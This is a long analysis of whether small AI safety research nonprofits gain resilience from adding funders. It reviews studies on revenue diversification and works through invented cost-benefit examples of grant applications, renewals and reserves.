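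An organization can also ask for money long before it runs out. Forethought researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. When it published its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it already had enough money for its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It wanted another $3.9 million to expand, and it was already hiring and had strong candidates. If donors said no, Forethought would hire fewer researchers than it wanted, but it could keep paying the ones it had. It could also wait six months for a slow foundation, or drop a funder that took up too much time. CAIP could do neither, because it had about five weeks of money left when it made its appeal.

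## Whether more sources of income make a nonprofit more resilient

Organizations without a year of funding like Forethought's often hear that they should diversify, by drawing income from more sources or spreading it more evenly across the ones they have. The purpose is resilience, the ability to keep working after losing a funder. Apart's and Lightcone's losses suggest that having several funders isn't always enough, but two cases are too few to judge the advice in general. Researchers have tested it using the tax returns of hundreds of thousands of US charities, and their results conflict.

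### Four outcomes that studies mix

The findings conflict partly because researchers define financial health differently. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who reviewed the research and described it in Nonprofit Quarterly, list revenue growth, volatility, assets, operating margins, fundraising spending and survival among the outcomes. Directors care mostly about steadier income, growth, survival and output (the amount of work the organization does).

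An organization can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose one institute receives $1 million a year from the same foundation for five years, while another grows from $500,000 to $3 million a year with a bad year in between. The first has steadier income and the second has grown more, but either could have done the better research. If the foundation leaves in year six, the first institute may close despite its five years of steady income.

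Several of the large studies measure how steady a nonprofit's income is by estimating it from past income and the general trend, then calculating how far actual income was from the estimate in either direction. An unexpected gift therefore makes income look unstable, just as an unexpected loss does.

### The concentration index

Most studies measure diversification with the concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and first used for trade and industries. To compute it, take each source's share of total income, square the shares and add them up:

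concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A concentration index adds up the squares of each funder's share of the budget. An organization with a single source of income has an index of 1. If one funder provides 80% of the budget and two others provide 10% each, the index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Four equal funders give 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. The organization with three funders is therefore about as concentrated as one with 1.5 equal funders.

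| Shares of income | Concentration index | Income lost if the largest funder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 90% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.66 | 80% |
| 70%, and ten funders at 3% each | 0.50 | 70% |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Four funders at 25% each | 0.25 | 25% |

Two organizations can both have an index of 0.50 even though one could lose 70% of its income in a single decision and the other only half. The index also doesn't reflect who the funders are. *A lack of response of the financial behaviors of biodiversity conservation nonprofits* points out that an organization's index stays the same if it switches from relying mostly on foundations to relying equally heavily on government grants.

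Many researchers reverse the index so that a higher number means more diversification. In *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016) subtract it from 1 and rescale the result, so that 0 means a single source of income and 1 means equal income from each source.

### The argument from portfolio theory

The usual argument for diversification comes from investing. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed that investors can reduce risk by holding assets that don't rise and fall together. Researchers who study nonprofits apply the same idea to income, treating each source as an asset.

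In this theory, the concentration index can be used to estimate how much total income varies. Suppose the money from any one funder typically varies by 40% from year to year, and funders make their decisions independently. Total income then varies by 40% multiplied by the square root of the index, which is 40% with one funder, about 32% with the 80-10-10 split and 20% with four equal funders. Having several funders offers less protection if they tend to withdraw together. If the four equal funders' giving had a correlation of 0.5, total income would vary by about 32%, the same as with the 80-10-10 split.

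Grants are often all or nothing, so it can be clearer to consider the chance that a funder leaves. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. An institute with a $1 million budget loses $200,000 a year on average, however many equal funders it has. With one funder, it has a 20% chance of losing everything. With four equal funders who decide independently, it has only a 0.16% chance of losing everything, but a 59% chance of losing at least one funder. Diversification is therefore worthwhile if the organization can survive losing a quarter of its income.

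Diversification may also give an organization more freedom. A director with one funder has a strong reason to choose projects that funder likes. Hung and Hager think a nonprofit with several sources can avoid this pressure, though they leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one.

### The case for a single main source

*Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue* (Denison, Yan and Butler, 2019) reports Peter Frumkin and Elizabeth Keating's argument that relying on one main source of income lowers a nonprofit's administrative and fundraising expenses. Each new kind of income needs its own skills and systems. An organization that writes good letters to donors may not know how to manage a government contract or run a shop.

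The problem is worse for organizations with few staff. The ASU Lodestar Center (2017), an Arizona State University center that studies nonprofits, argues that nonprofits become less stable when they take on more kinds of income than their staff can manage. It recommends waiting until existing income produces a surplus before adding another kind. That advice is hard to follow for a director whose main funder is already leaving, but it is consistent with what Apart's leaders learned about how long it takes to bring in new donors.

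A new source of income can also reduce income from an existing one. Hung and Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, feels he has done his part, and ignores the next appeal. The museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 donation.

Specialization may help a nonprofit grow as well. William Foster of the Bridgespan Group, who studied the growth of large nonprofits with Gail Fine, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that 90% of the organizations that reach $50 million get 90% of their money from a single source. By a source he means a kind of funding, such as government money or public donations, so a charity with a million small donors would count as having one.

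Foster's figure describes organizations that succeeded, so it leaves out any that relied on one kind of funding and closed, and there may be many of those. It is also less useful to an institute that wants to stay at nine people than to one trying to reach $50 million.

### Does diversification make income steadier?

The best-known evidence that more sources of income help comes from Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*. They used tax returns from almost 300,000 US nonprofits between 1991 and 2003, and divided income into earned income (such as fees and sales), investments and contributions. Income was steadier at nonprofits that relied more equally on the three, and less steady at those that relied mainly on donations. Stater gave universities as an example, because they have tuition, endowments and gifts. But size mattered more than diversification,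 and a nine-person institute is much smaller than a university and has no students paying tuition.

Foster took some comfort from the study, saying it showed that the first 5 or 10% of diversification matters most, so an organization needn't build three equal sources. That finding may come partly from the formula for the concentration index. Moving from one source to a 90-10 split lowers the index by 0.18, while moving from 60-40 to 50-50 lowers it by only 0.02. Researchers who assume that steadiness improves in line with the index will find that the first 10% helps most, whatever the data look like. Grasse and Lam argue in *Financing Canadian Charities* that researchers should test for diminishing returns directly.

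Chikoto and colleagues ran a similar test on 103,701 nonprofits and found no link between diversification and steady income, whether they divided income into 3, 4, 7 or 13 types. Among nonprofits whose variety came mainly from different kinds of donated income, the group closest to a research institute, three of the four ways of dividing income showed no effect, and the other linked diversification with slightly less steady income. Among nonprofits with several kinds of earned income, more diversification went with less steady income in all four.

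The results of these two large studies conflict, even though both used the same general measure of volatility and many of the same controls. They cover different years, and Carroll and Stater followed organizations over time, while Chikoto and colleagues looked at volatility in a single year, 2003. I wouldn't choose between them on sample size, since 100,000 organizations are more than enough.

The effect of diversifying may depend on which source of income replaces which. Mayer, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility for Nonprofit Organizations*, found that nonprofits had steadier income when they diversified by replacing either earned income or investment income with donations, but their expected income fell in the first case and rose in the second. Neither case describes a grant-funded institute considering selling research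 services, so its director can't simply reverse the results.

Denison and colleagues compared types of income across more than 100,000 nonprofits from 1998 to 2003. Organizations that got ten percentage points more of their income from donations, and ten fewer from government grants, had annual growth about 0.6 points higher and volatility about 2.9 points higher. Those that relied more on program fees had steadier income but slower growth. The model adds up the effects of each type separately, so it can't detect any benefit from combining types that move in different directions. It also explained less than 5% of the variation in growth between organizations and about 9% of the variation in volatility.

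### What happened in the 2008 recession

A director mostly wants protection in a bad year. Su Young Choi's 2025 University of Georgia dissertation, *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility Before, During, and After External Crisis?*, tests whether more sources of income provide it. The study followed 10,661 US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and divided their income into government grants, private donations, program fees and investments. It compares each organization with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between organizations, such as a famous name.

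Before the recession, more diversified nonprofits had steadier income. During the recession and the three years after it, Choi found no clear benefit from diversification. This is probably because different types of income fell together, as markets dropped and donors and customers had less money.

The benefit in normal times was also small, and few directors would rebuild their fundraising for it. In a version of the analysis that treats only 2008 and 2009 as the recession, going from one type of income to an even spread lowered volatility by 0.156 on Choi's logarithmic scale. For a nonprofit with an income of $1 million, the typical gap between expected and actual income would shrink from about $140,000 to $120,000.

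For 2008 and 2009, Choi reports that diversification raised volatility by 0.108 points. In models of this kind, such a figure is usually the change from the earlier effect. If so here, diversification still reduced volatility slightly during the recession, by about 0.05 points, but much less than before.

The results differed by field. Education, healthcare and human service nonprofits got no significant benefit from diversification. Arts groups and "public and social benefit" groups, a category that includes science and social science research, benefited before the recession but not once it came, and afterwards diversification was associated with less steady income. Government grants and program fees made income steadier, while investments made it less steady.

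*Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023) reports a more hopeful result from almost the same period, 2008 to 2012. It examines extreme losses as well as ordinary variation. Nonprofits whose sources tended to move in opposite directions had steadier income and less risk of an extreme loss. This is compatible with Choi's finding, because an even split among sources offers little protection if they all fall in a recession.

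### Growth, survival and output

The evidence on growth mostly favors concentration. Chikoto and colleagues found that more diversified nonprofits grew more slowly over the next five years when income was divided into 7 or 13 types. For those with several kinds of donated income, going from complete concentration to an even spread meant about 16 percentage points less growth over those five years. A more realistic shift, a quarter as large, would mean about four points less, or under one point a year. According to Denison and colleagues, an earlier study by Chikoto and Neely found a similar effect in the short term but the opposite in the long term.

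Average yearly growth can be misleading when income is volatile. If an institute's income goes from $100,000 to $1 million one year and back to $100,000 the next, it grows by 900% and then shrinks by 90%, so its average yearly growth is 405% even though it ended where it began. This may account for some of the 0.98 correlation that Denison and colleagues found between average yearly growth and volatility, which they took as strong evidence that nonprofits have to accept risk in order to grow.

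Survival is closest to what directors mean by resilience, but there is little evidence on it. In 1991 Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four signs that a nonprofit is financially vulnerable. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, lists them as low net assets compared with income, concentrated income, low administrative costs and low surpluses. Low administrative costs make a charity's overhead ratio look attractive, but they are on the list because a lean organization has less to cut before it has to cut programs.

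Later researchers tested these signs against nonprofits that had closed or got into trouble. Denison and colleagues report that Hager found the signs predicted closure for some types of arts organization but not others. Another team concluded that neither Tuckman and Chang's model nor one designed for companies worked well. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* studied 11,335 US organizations from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their financial health. Emergency organizations are unusual because a disaster can bring a surge in both donations and work.

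Nonprofits with more diversified revenue seem to produce more. Berrett and Holliday (2018), in *The Effect of Revenue Diversification on Output Creation in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that diversified revenue went with greater output than concentrated revenue. Using data on over 5,000 arts and cultural organizations, Kim (2014) found that the more diversified ones attracted more visitors over time. But this result depended heavily on how Kim measured diversification, and an organization's main source of funding offered a simpler explanation.

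Attendance is also a tricky outcome to use because it can itself affect diversification. If a theater that relies on donations puts on a popular play, it sells more tickets, and its income becomes more diversified because ticket sales make up a larger share. Research has no obvious equivalent of attendance, and counting papers could easily encourage an institute to write short ones.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

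A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. In 2019, two teams each published one on income diversification. Hung and Lu (2023) give the details of both in *Meta-Analysis for Nonprofit Research*.

| | Hung and Hager | Lu, Lin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 40 | 23 |
| Separate estimates | 296 | 258 |
| Outcome | Financial health | Financial capacity and vulnerability, separately |
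| Average result | Small positive link | No link with vulnerability, small negative link with capacity |

Hung and Hager's average covers a wide range of results. In his dissertation, Hung says that about half the studies of diversification and financial health found a benefit and half found the opposite. Hung and Hager tested seven possible reasons for the variation, and three mattered: how a study measured diversification, whether it used American data, and whether it came out before 2011. The three did not include the field the nonprofits worked in or whether a study looked at financial capacity or another kind of financial health.

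Lu and colleagues distinguished between capacity (roughly, the money an organization has to work with) and vulnerability (its risk of financial trouble). Their results also depended on how many income sources a study counted, which years it covered, and whether it accounted for the organizations' size.

The two averages differ in direction, but both are small, and the two teams chose different studies and grouped the outcomes differently. Both teams also had less independent evidence than their hundreds of estimates suggest. Hung and Hager averaged about seven estimates per study and Lu and colleagues about eleven, often from the same organizations, and many of the studies used the same US tax data.

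*Income diversity and nonprofit financial health*, by Chang, Tuckman and Chikoto-Schultz, is more favorable to diversification. It describes mixed results but a general pattern of greater stability among diversified nonprofits. It is an older style of review, which discusses a selection of the literature rather than averaging all of it. If diversification had a large effect on the typical charity, the two kinds of review would probably agree at least on its direction.

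### Kinds of income and numbers of funders

For a small research institute, the biggest problem with these studies is that nearly all of them count kinds of income, while an AI safety director usually wants to know whether to go from one foundation to five. US tax returns group gifts from foundations with gifts from individuals, so even the 13-type version of the index generally counts five foundations as one source.

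Measuring diversification by type of income can rank organizations in the wrong order. Suppose one institute gets $1 million from a single foundation and earns $50,000 in bank interest. Its concentration index by type of income is 0.91. A second institute gets $200,000 from each of five foundations and earns no interest, so its index is 1 by type of income but 0.20 by funder. A researcher using tax data would call the first institute more diversified, even though it would lose 95% of its income if its one foundation stopped funding it.

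Chikoto and colleagues show how much detail broad categories can hide. Suppose one organization has sources of $1, $49 and $50, and another has $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher combines the first two sources, both organizations have a concentration index of 0.50. If all three are kept separate, the indexes are 0.49 and 0.375. Their study separates sources only as far as tax returns allow, which isn't far enough to identify individual funders.

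The closest evidence comes from government funding. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding* followed US international development nonprofits from 1995 to 2014. Nonprofits that got more from a major government funder got significantly less from other government funders, though the effect was weaker in larger organizations. Other agencies may have decided that these nonprofits already had enough money, or the nonprofits may have stopped asking. A small organization with one generous funder may therefore find it hard to keep several others of the same kind.

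Research on adding different kinds of income probably overstates both the difficulty and the benefit of adding another foundation. Raising money from a second foundation requires much the same skills as raising it from the first, so it should take less work than starting a consulting business. But two foundations in the same field read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their decisions are less likely to be independent than those of a foundation and a paying customer.

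### Cause and effect, and the organizations missing from the data

Funders like organizations that are already doing well, so an institute may have many funders because it is strong, as could be true of FAR.AI. *Organizational Capacity, Resource Environment, and Revenue Diversification Among Chinese Nonprofit Organizations* (Guan, Dong and Lu, 2025) used a national survey of Chinese social service nonprofits to study what leads an organization to diversify, and found large differences between organizations. If capable staff bring in both more funders and steadier income, comparing organizations could make diversification look like the cause of the steadier income.

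Losing a funder can also make an organization look more diversified. If the institute with an 80-10-10 split loses its largest funder, it loses four-fifths of its income, but its concentration index falls from 0.66 to 0.50 because it now has two equal funders. An analyst comparing income with diversification in the same year could conclude that diversification is bad for income.

To reduce these problems, Chikoto and colleagues measured diversification before the growth they were trying to explain, and Choi compared each organization with itself over time. But if an institute hires an excellent director who finds three funders and also steadies the budget, the new funders may still appear to be the reason the budget is steadier.

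The data also leave out many failures. Choi kept only nonprofits with returns for at least seven of the nine years. A charity that lost its main funder in 2008 and closed the next year would have filed at most six returns. Denison and colleagues dropped any organization that was missing a single year out of six, and Chikoto and colleagues needed five years of growth. These rules make sense for studying income over time, but they remove organizations that closed quickly, which a study of resilience most needs. If nonprofits with concentrated income close more often, looking only at survivors would make concentration seem safer than it is.

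Very small organizations are missing because charities with less than $25,000 in annual receipts didn't have to file the returns that Denison and colleagues used. A nine-person institute is well above that threshold. The typical organization in their sample had an income of about $750,000 in 2000 dollars, close to that of many small research groups. But the organizations were about 20 years old on average, and a three-year-old institute could not have been in the sample.

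Of the 104,691 nonprofits that Denison and colleagues sorted by field, only about 1% did research (737 in science and technology and 297 in social science research). A study of whether five foundations protect an AI safety institute better than one would have to follow such institutes from their founding, record each funder by name, and keep the institutes that close in the data.

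## When another funder costs more than it is worth

Until someone does such a study, a director has to decide whether another funder is worth it using estimates from their own organization: how long an application takes, how often one succeeds, what an hour of staff time is worth, how likely the main funder is to leave, and how much the new money would help if the main funder left. Most of these are guesses, but an invented example can show which ones would change the decision.

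### The cost of winning a grant

A successful applicant has usually spent time on failed applications too, and still has to report to the funder. The full cost is:

cost of winning a grant = (hours per application ÷ chance of success + reporting hours) × value of an hour

Suppose an institute gets its whole $1 million budget from one funder, and its director wants $250,000 a year from elsewhere. An hour of the director's time is worth $150, and one application in four succeeds. The director could try to win five small grants or one large one.

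| | Five $50,000 grants | One $250,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per application | 60 | 120 |
| Applications needed, on average | 20 | 4 |
| Total hours applying | 1,200 | 480 |
| Total hours reporting | 100 | 40 |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $195,000 | $78,000 |

The institute gets $250,000 to spend either way. The director gives up 1,300 hours of other work (about two-thirds of a working year) in one case and 520 hours in the other.

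A 25% success rate is realistic for some charity funders. Giving Evidence's *Improving your fundraising hit-rate* (2012) reports that BBC Children in Need rejected three charities for each one it supported. The reporting hours are also plausible. *Why Do We Bother?* (Bolduc, 2021) puts monitoring and reporting at about eight hours a year for a typical grant, and often 30 or more over its lifetime. The 60- and 120-hour figures are well above what most foundation grantees say a proposal takes, because the figures include finding the funder and getting to know its staff.

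Directors could still be underestimating the staff time that applications take. When Giving Evidence asked UK charities how many applications they made and how long each one took, the answers added up to only about half the staff time the charities spent on applications. If our director has made the same mistake, the true figures are close to double those in the table.

The five small grants also require 20 suitable funders. Only six of the AI safety funders in Manifund's overview take general applications. If the institute applied to all six, with a 25% chance at each, it would have an 82% chance of winning at least one grant but only about a 1 in 200 chance of winning five.

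### What the protection is worth

The benefit of a second funder depends partly on how likely the first one is to leave:

yearly value of resilience = chance the main funder leaves × loss the new money prevents

Suppose the main funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. With no other money, the institute would close and lose a year of work worth $1 million. With $250,000 from elsewhere, it could keep a few researchers, who would do $250,000 worth of work. Keeping them together would also save $150,000 of the cost of rebuilding from nothing. The loss falls from $1 million to $600,000, so the protection is worth 10% of $400,000, or $40,000 a year.

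Even perfect protection would be worth only $100,000 a year to this institute, equal to the value of 667 hours of the director's time. The five small grants take almost twice that many hours.

The loss could be larger than a year's budget. If closing would break up a team that took years to assemble, the institute might lose $3 million worth of work, and $250,000 might cut the loss to $2 million. The protection would then be worth $100,000 a year, more than the $78,000 cost of the large grant. But researchers from a closed institute often continue their work elsewhere, so a director who cares about the field as a whole might put the loss at less than $1 million.

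### Additional and replacement dollars

The comparison changes if the main funder responds to the new grant by giving less. A dollar from a new funder is additional if it enlarges the budget, and a replacement if it takes the place of one that an existing funder would have given.

If the $250,000 is additional, the institute's budget rises to $1.25 million and it gains some protection. If the main funder responds by cutting its own grant to $750,000, the budget stays at $1 million and the institute gains only the protection, worth $40,000.

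The additional money is worth $265,000, which is $250,000 in new money plus $40,000 for the prevented loss, minus $25,000 that would otherwise be counted twice. The $25,000 is a tenth of the new money, because in the one year in ten when the main funder leaves, the $250,000 is also part of the prevented loss.

| Value of an hour | Cost of five small grants | Cost of one large grant |
|---|---|---|
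| $75 | $97,500 | $39,000 |
| $150 | $195,000 | $78,000 |
| $250 | $325,000 | $130,000 |
| $300 | $390,000 | $156,000 |

At $150 an hour, both plans are worthwhile only if the money is additional. At $300 an hour, the five small grants cost more than they bring in, even if every dollar is additional. The same is true at $250 an hour, the most that Open Philanthropy offered declined applicants for each hour beyond the first ten. The large grant is worth winning at every rate in the table if the money is additional. If it is replacement money, the grant is barely worth winning at $75 an hour and not worth winning at the other rates.

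If time is valued at $150 an hour, the main funder's chance of leaving would have to be at least 49% a year for replacement money from the five small grants to be worth the time, or 19.5% for the large one. If the main funder is certain to leave, there is no difference between additional and replacement dollars, because the institute would otherwise have no money.

Many real cases are somewhere between the two. For example, the main funder might cut its grant by 30 cents for each new dollar. In the example above, the five small grants are worth raising if the cut is less than about 31 cents per new dollar, and the large grant is worth raising if the cut is less than about 83 cents.

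A director can try to learn whether new money would replace the main funder's money or add to it by asking that funder what it would do if the institute raised $250,000 elsewhere. The question needn't be awkward, since Coefficient Giving already asks applicants how they would use grants of different sizes. If the grantmaker says the institute should have a budget of $1 million, whoever pays for it, the new money would probably replace part of its grant. The $250,000 could add to the budget if the grantmaker thinks the institute could use $1.5 million but will pay only $1 million itself.

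Funders who coordinate can make replacement more likely. *Lightcone Commons*, the 2026 post announcing the shared grant round, says the platform helps funders split the cost of projects they both want to support. If two funders would each have paid an institute's full $500,000 request, splitting it saves each of them $250,000 and gives the institute no extra money.

A matching offer can justify an application that otherwise wouldn't be worth the time. Jaan Tallinn made $10 million for the first round conditional on other funders giving $10 million. If a funder makes the same kind of offer to a single institute, each dollar the institute raises elsewhere brings in another from that funder.

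### When to stop looking

The table uses the same rate for every hour, but a director who has already spent 300 hours on fundraising has probably given up their least useful other work, so further hours would take time from more useful work. Suppose the first 300 hours are worth $150 each and later hours are worth $300 each.

Each $50,000 grant takes 260 hours in all. The first costs $39,000 and is worth winning. The second uses the last 40 of the cheaper hours and 220 of the expensive ones, so it costs $72,000, which is more than it brings in. The director should stop after the first small grant, even though five grants looked worthwhile together at a flat rate of $150 an hour. One large grant would cost $111,000 on the same assumptions and would still be worth winning if the money is additional.

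An organization can have too many funders for one person to manage. A charity told Giving Evidence that its chief executive had recently left for the sake of her health, partly because of the strain of managing 15 funding streams without a fundraiser.

Asking an existing or likely funder for more may take much less time than finding a new one. Giving Evidence cites 2004 data from the Center for Effective Philanthropy in which a $10,000 grant took seven hours of application and monitoring and a $100,000 grant took 12. The extra $90,000 took five more hours, or $18,000 an hour. The figures are old, leave out failed applications and compare different grants, so they don't prove that a grantee could have had ten times as much by asking, but they suggest trying for one bigger grant before starting on another small one.

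If the director mainly wants to hire another researcher, the best first step is probably to ask the main funder for a larger renewal. The extra money wouldn't protect the institute if that funder left.

### Renewals and reused applications

The first year with a new funder usually takes the most staff time. Coefficient Giving says its renewal investigations can be faster and simpler than the original ones, and it may skip the first internal stage if the new grant isn't much larger than the last.

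Suppose the institute keeps its $250,000 funder for three years. It spends 520 hours in the first year and 100 in each of the next two (60 on a successful renewal and 40 on reporting). That averages 240 hours, or $36,000, a year. The protection is worth $40,000, so the large grant is now worth slightly more than it costs, even as replacement money. If each small grant takes 30 hours to renew and 20 to report on, the five together cost an average of $90,000 a year, which is still more than they are worth as replacement money.

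This result depends on the new funder staying. If the new funder also has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the main funder, then once the first grant ends, the protection from replacement money is worth only $13,500 a year. With two funders to lose, the institute has the same expected loss of grant money as before, and its only gain is a lower chance of the extra $150,000 loss from closing completely. If the main funder would make up the difference when the new one left, the protection would be worth $36,000.

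Reusing material can save more time than renewals, at least for small grants. Suppose the first application for a $50,000 grant takes 60 hours and each later one takes 20, because the director adapts the same proposal. Twenty applications then take 440 hours instead of 1,200. With reporting, the five grants cost $81,000 instead of $195,000, almost the same as the one large grant.

In AI safety, some applications need no adapting. Anyone who fills in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rolling form also automatically applies for a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that the fund makes outside its main rounds. According to Manifund, Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and two other funders, and carries unfunded ones over to later rounds. An institute that has already written a good proposal can enter these rounds with very little extra work.

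Small differences between funders' forms can use up much of the time saved by reusing a proposal. Exponent Philanthropy's *Why Your Net Grant Matters* lists common causes of rewriting, including character limits, special budget formats and unusual ways of measuring results. Giving Evidence suggested in 2012 that charities reuse material when the chance of success is low and the grant is small, and not apply when even a reused proposal would take too long.

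### How likely the main funder is to leave

The 10% chance of losing the main funder is the hardest number in the example to estimate. Doubling it would double the value of the protection that replacement money provides.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's money, stopped funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. The cuts fell on particular kinds of work, so that figure was a poor guide to any one grantee's risk of losing the foundation's support. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds (the possible moral importance of AI systems) among the areas affected. An organization working only on one of these could have lost all its money from the foundation, while most grantees were safe.

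Good work alone would not have prevented this. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. In the same discussion, Dustin Moskovitz said he had limited energy for areas he felt less sure about, and that some of them caused problems besides the expense, such as harm to the wider movement's reputation. A director can look for the same warning signs by asking whether the work is unusual, whether the funder's leaders have to defend it, and whether anyone senior there feels strongly about it.

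According to a comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another funder promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. *EA Organization Updates October 2025* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. An organization in that area that had survived until then had a chance of getting Good Ventures' funding again.

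Funders can also shrink without announcing that they are dropping any grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but Manifund found only $1.2 million in its public database for 2025. The fund closed to new applicants in 2026, and a successor replaced it. For an institute that relied on the fund at the end of 2024, the 49% chance that would justify five small replacement grants may have been plausible.

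Coefficient Giving seems to depend less on one fortune than it used to. Its 2025 letter says it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. A grant is therefore less likely to end because one couple changes their mind. But the same grantmaker may still decide which institutes to recommend, and if that person loses confidence in an institute, several donors could stop funding it at once.

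### What else a second funder can change

A second funder may make the first more willing to stay. Moskovitz wrote that he hoped a more diverse group would fund everything Good Ventures supports, so that others would share the financial and other burdens. If another funder's support lowered the main funder's chance of leaving from 10% to 5%, the institute's expected yearly loss would fall from $100,000 to $30,000. That $70,000 reduction would nearly cover the $78,000 cost of the large grant in a single year.

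Another grant could also make it easier for the main funder to leave. When Good Ventures announced its cuts, it hoped that other donors would take on some of the work. A funder that has to drop a grantee may choose one that will survive without it. If the new grant raises the chance of losing the main funder from 10% to 15%, the protection is worth only $10,000 a year. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is more common, so a director should ask the grantmaker.

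The new money may have fewer restrictions, which can matter more than the amount. The institute can spend it on the projects it thinks most useful, or on its core staff if the main funder leaves. Small donors often let the organization decide how to spend their money, so $50,000 from them may do more than $50,000 from a foundation that wants a particular study.

Restrictions can remove the protection altogether. If the new $250,000 can pay only for one project, it won't cover the rent or the director's salary, and the institute may have to close anyway. Apart Research was in a similar position in 2025.

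Independence has some value too. A think tank that advises a European government may not want to appear controlled by an American foundation, and a group that criticizes AI companies may prefer donors with no stake in them. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because it objected to a researcher's public statements. An institute with two funders can more safely risk annoying one of them, although both may object to the same statement.

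In Nonprofit Quarterly, Hung and Hager describe another benefit, which they call community embeddedness. Looking for new sources of money makes an organization known to more people, and nonprofits with stronger community ties tend to survive longer. But they may have those ties because they are good at their work, so it would be unwise to add much to the $40,000 for this benefit.

### Cheaper protection

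A director who mostly wants protection should also consider ways to get it without a second funder, most obviously by building reserves. If the institute saves 5% of its budget each year, it will have $250,000 after five years without writing any more applications. That would protect it about as well as $250,000 from another funder, at least the first time the main funder leaves.

Saving still means the institute does less research now. Suppose research done this year is worth 10% more than the same research done next year, and the savings earn 4% interest. Holding $250,000 then costs about $15,000 a year, well under the $40,000 the protection is worth. If the director had to raise the whole reserve with a new grant, at a cost of $78,000 spread over five years, the total would be about $30,600 a year, still less than $40,000.

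A director who thinks advanced AI will arrive very soon may prefer to spend money on research now rather than hold it in reserve. If research is worth 20% more this year than next, holding the reserve costs $40,000 a year, which cancels out the value of its protection even before counting the staff time spent raising it.

A reserve requires no reports, and the institute can't lose it to a change in a funder's priorities. But it can be spent only once, while a second funder may keep giving. It also has to come from unrestricted money, and the main funder may decide that an institute with $250,000 in the bank needs a smaller grant. No studies seem to compare reserves with second funders for small research groups. The closest advice is in the ASU Lodestar Center's *Rethinking Revenue Diversity*, which recommends that small nonprofits wait to diversify until they can absorb a loss.

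Longer grants give a funder fewer chances to refuse renewal. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing, an institute on one-year grants has a 47% chance of at least one refusal in six decisions. With two-year grants, it makes three requests in the same period, and the chance falls to 27%. This may overstate the benefit, because a funder that is slowly losing interest could be twice as likely to refuse after two years as after one. Even then, the institute would write fewer applications. Some organizations get grants longer than two years. For example, Manifund lists a three-year general support grant from Coefficient Giving to BlueDot Impact.

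With enough warning, an institute can wait until it needs a second funder before looking for one. Finding the $250,000 costs $78,000 whenever the director does it. If the director searches only after hearing that the main funder will leave, which happens one year in ten, the cost averages $7,800 a year. A year's warning is probably enough to raise the money from one or two foundations, but three months isn't.

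Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team often gives departing grantees a final year of money. That would be enough warning, but a director can't count on getting it. A director can also ask a funder informally, a year ahead, whether it is likely to renew. The answer won't bind the funder, but a hesitant one is a good reason to start looking for another.

Some funders are slow to give a clear answer. Oliver Habryka wrote in the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures that Open Philanthropy took six months to tell Lightcone it wouldn't fund any project except LessWrong. Until then, he had expected to explain what the other projects needed. For an institute with nine months of runway, a six-month wait would leave three months to find another funder.

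The cheapest protection may be a second funder who knows the institute well but hasn't yet given it much. Spending 20 hours of the director's time a year on calls and updates would cost $3,000. Given a 10% chance of losing the main funder, this pays for itself if it would reduce the resulting loss by $30,000. Knowing a grantmaker who could start a grant investigation the week the institute lost its main funder might easily do that.

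A small, quick grant can start such a relationship. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for approving Speculation Grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a successful applicant is guaranteed a place in the next main round. BlueDot Impact offers to introduce the new projects it funds to larger funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview.

Even friendly funders can be late. Lightcone Commons aimed to make recommendations around October 23, 2026, but had not published a list of grantees by November 1, although it appears to have told some of them privately. By then, Schmidt Sciences had also announced no winners from two AI safety calls whose decisions were due in the summer. An institute that plans to replace its main funder in an emergency should have enough reserves to cover a few extra months.

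Waiting may also improve the odds of winning a grant. In February 2026, before going public, Anthropic opened an offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. If new donors such as these employees raised the chance of winning a $250,000 grant from 25% to 50%, the cost of winning it would fall from $78,000 to $42,000. But other institutes will be asking the same people, so a director with little runway shouldn't count on better odds.

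### The smallest grant worth applying for

A grant is worth pursuing only if it is at least as large as the cost of winning it, so a director can use that cost as the minimum grant size.

A grant of replacement money has to be much larger to be worth pursuing. In the example, $250,000 of replacement money gives protection worth $40,000 a year, or 16 cents per dollar, so the minimum worthwhile grant is the cost of winning it divided by 0.16. The table values staff time at $150 an hour; at $300, every minimum doubles.

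| Application | Chance of success | Reporting | Minimum if additional | Minimum if replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
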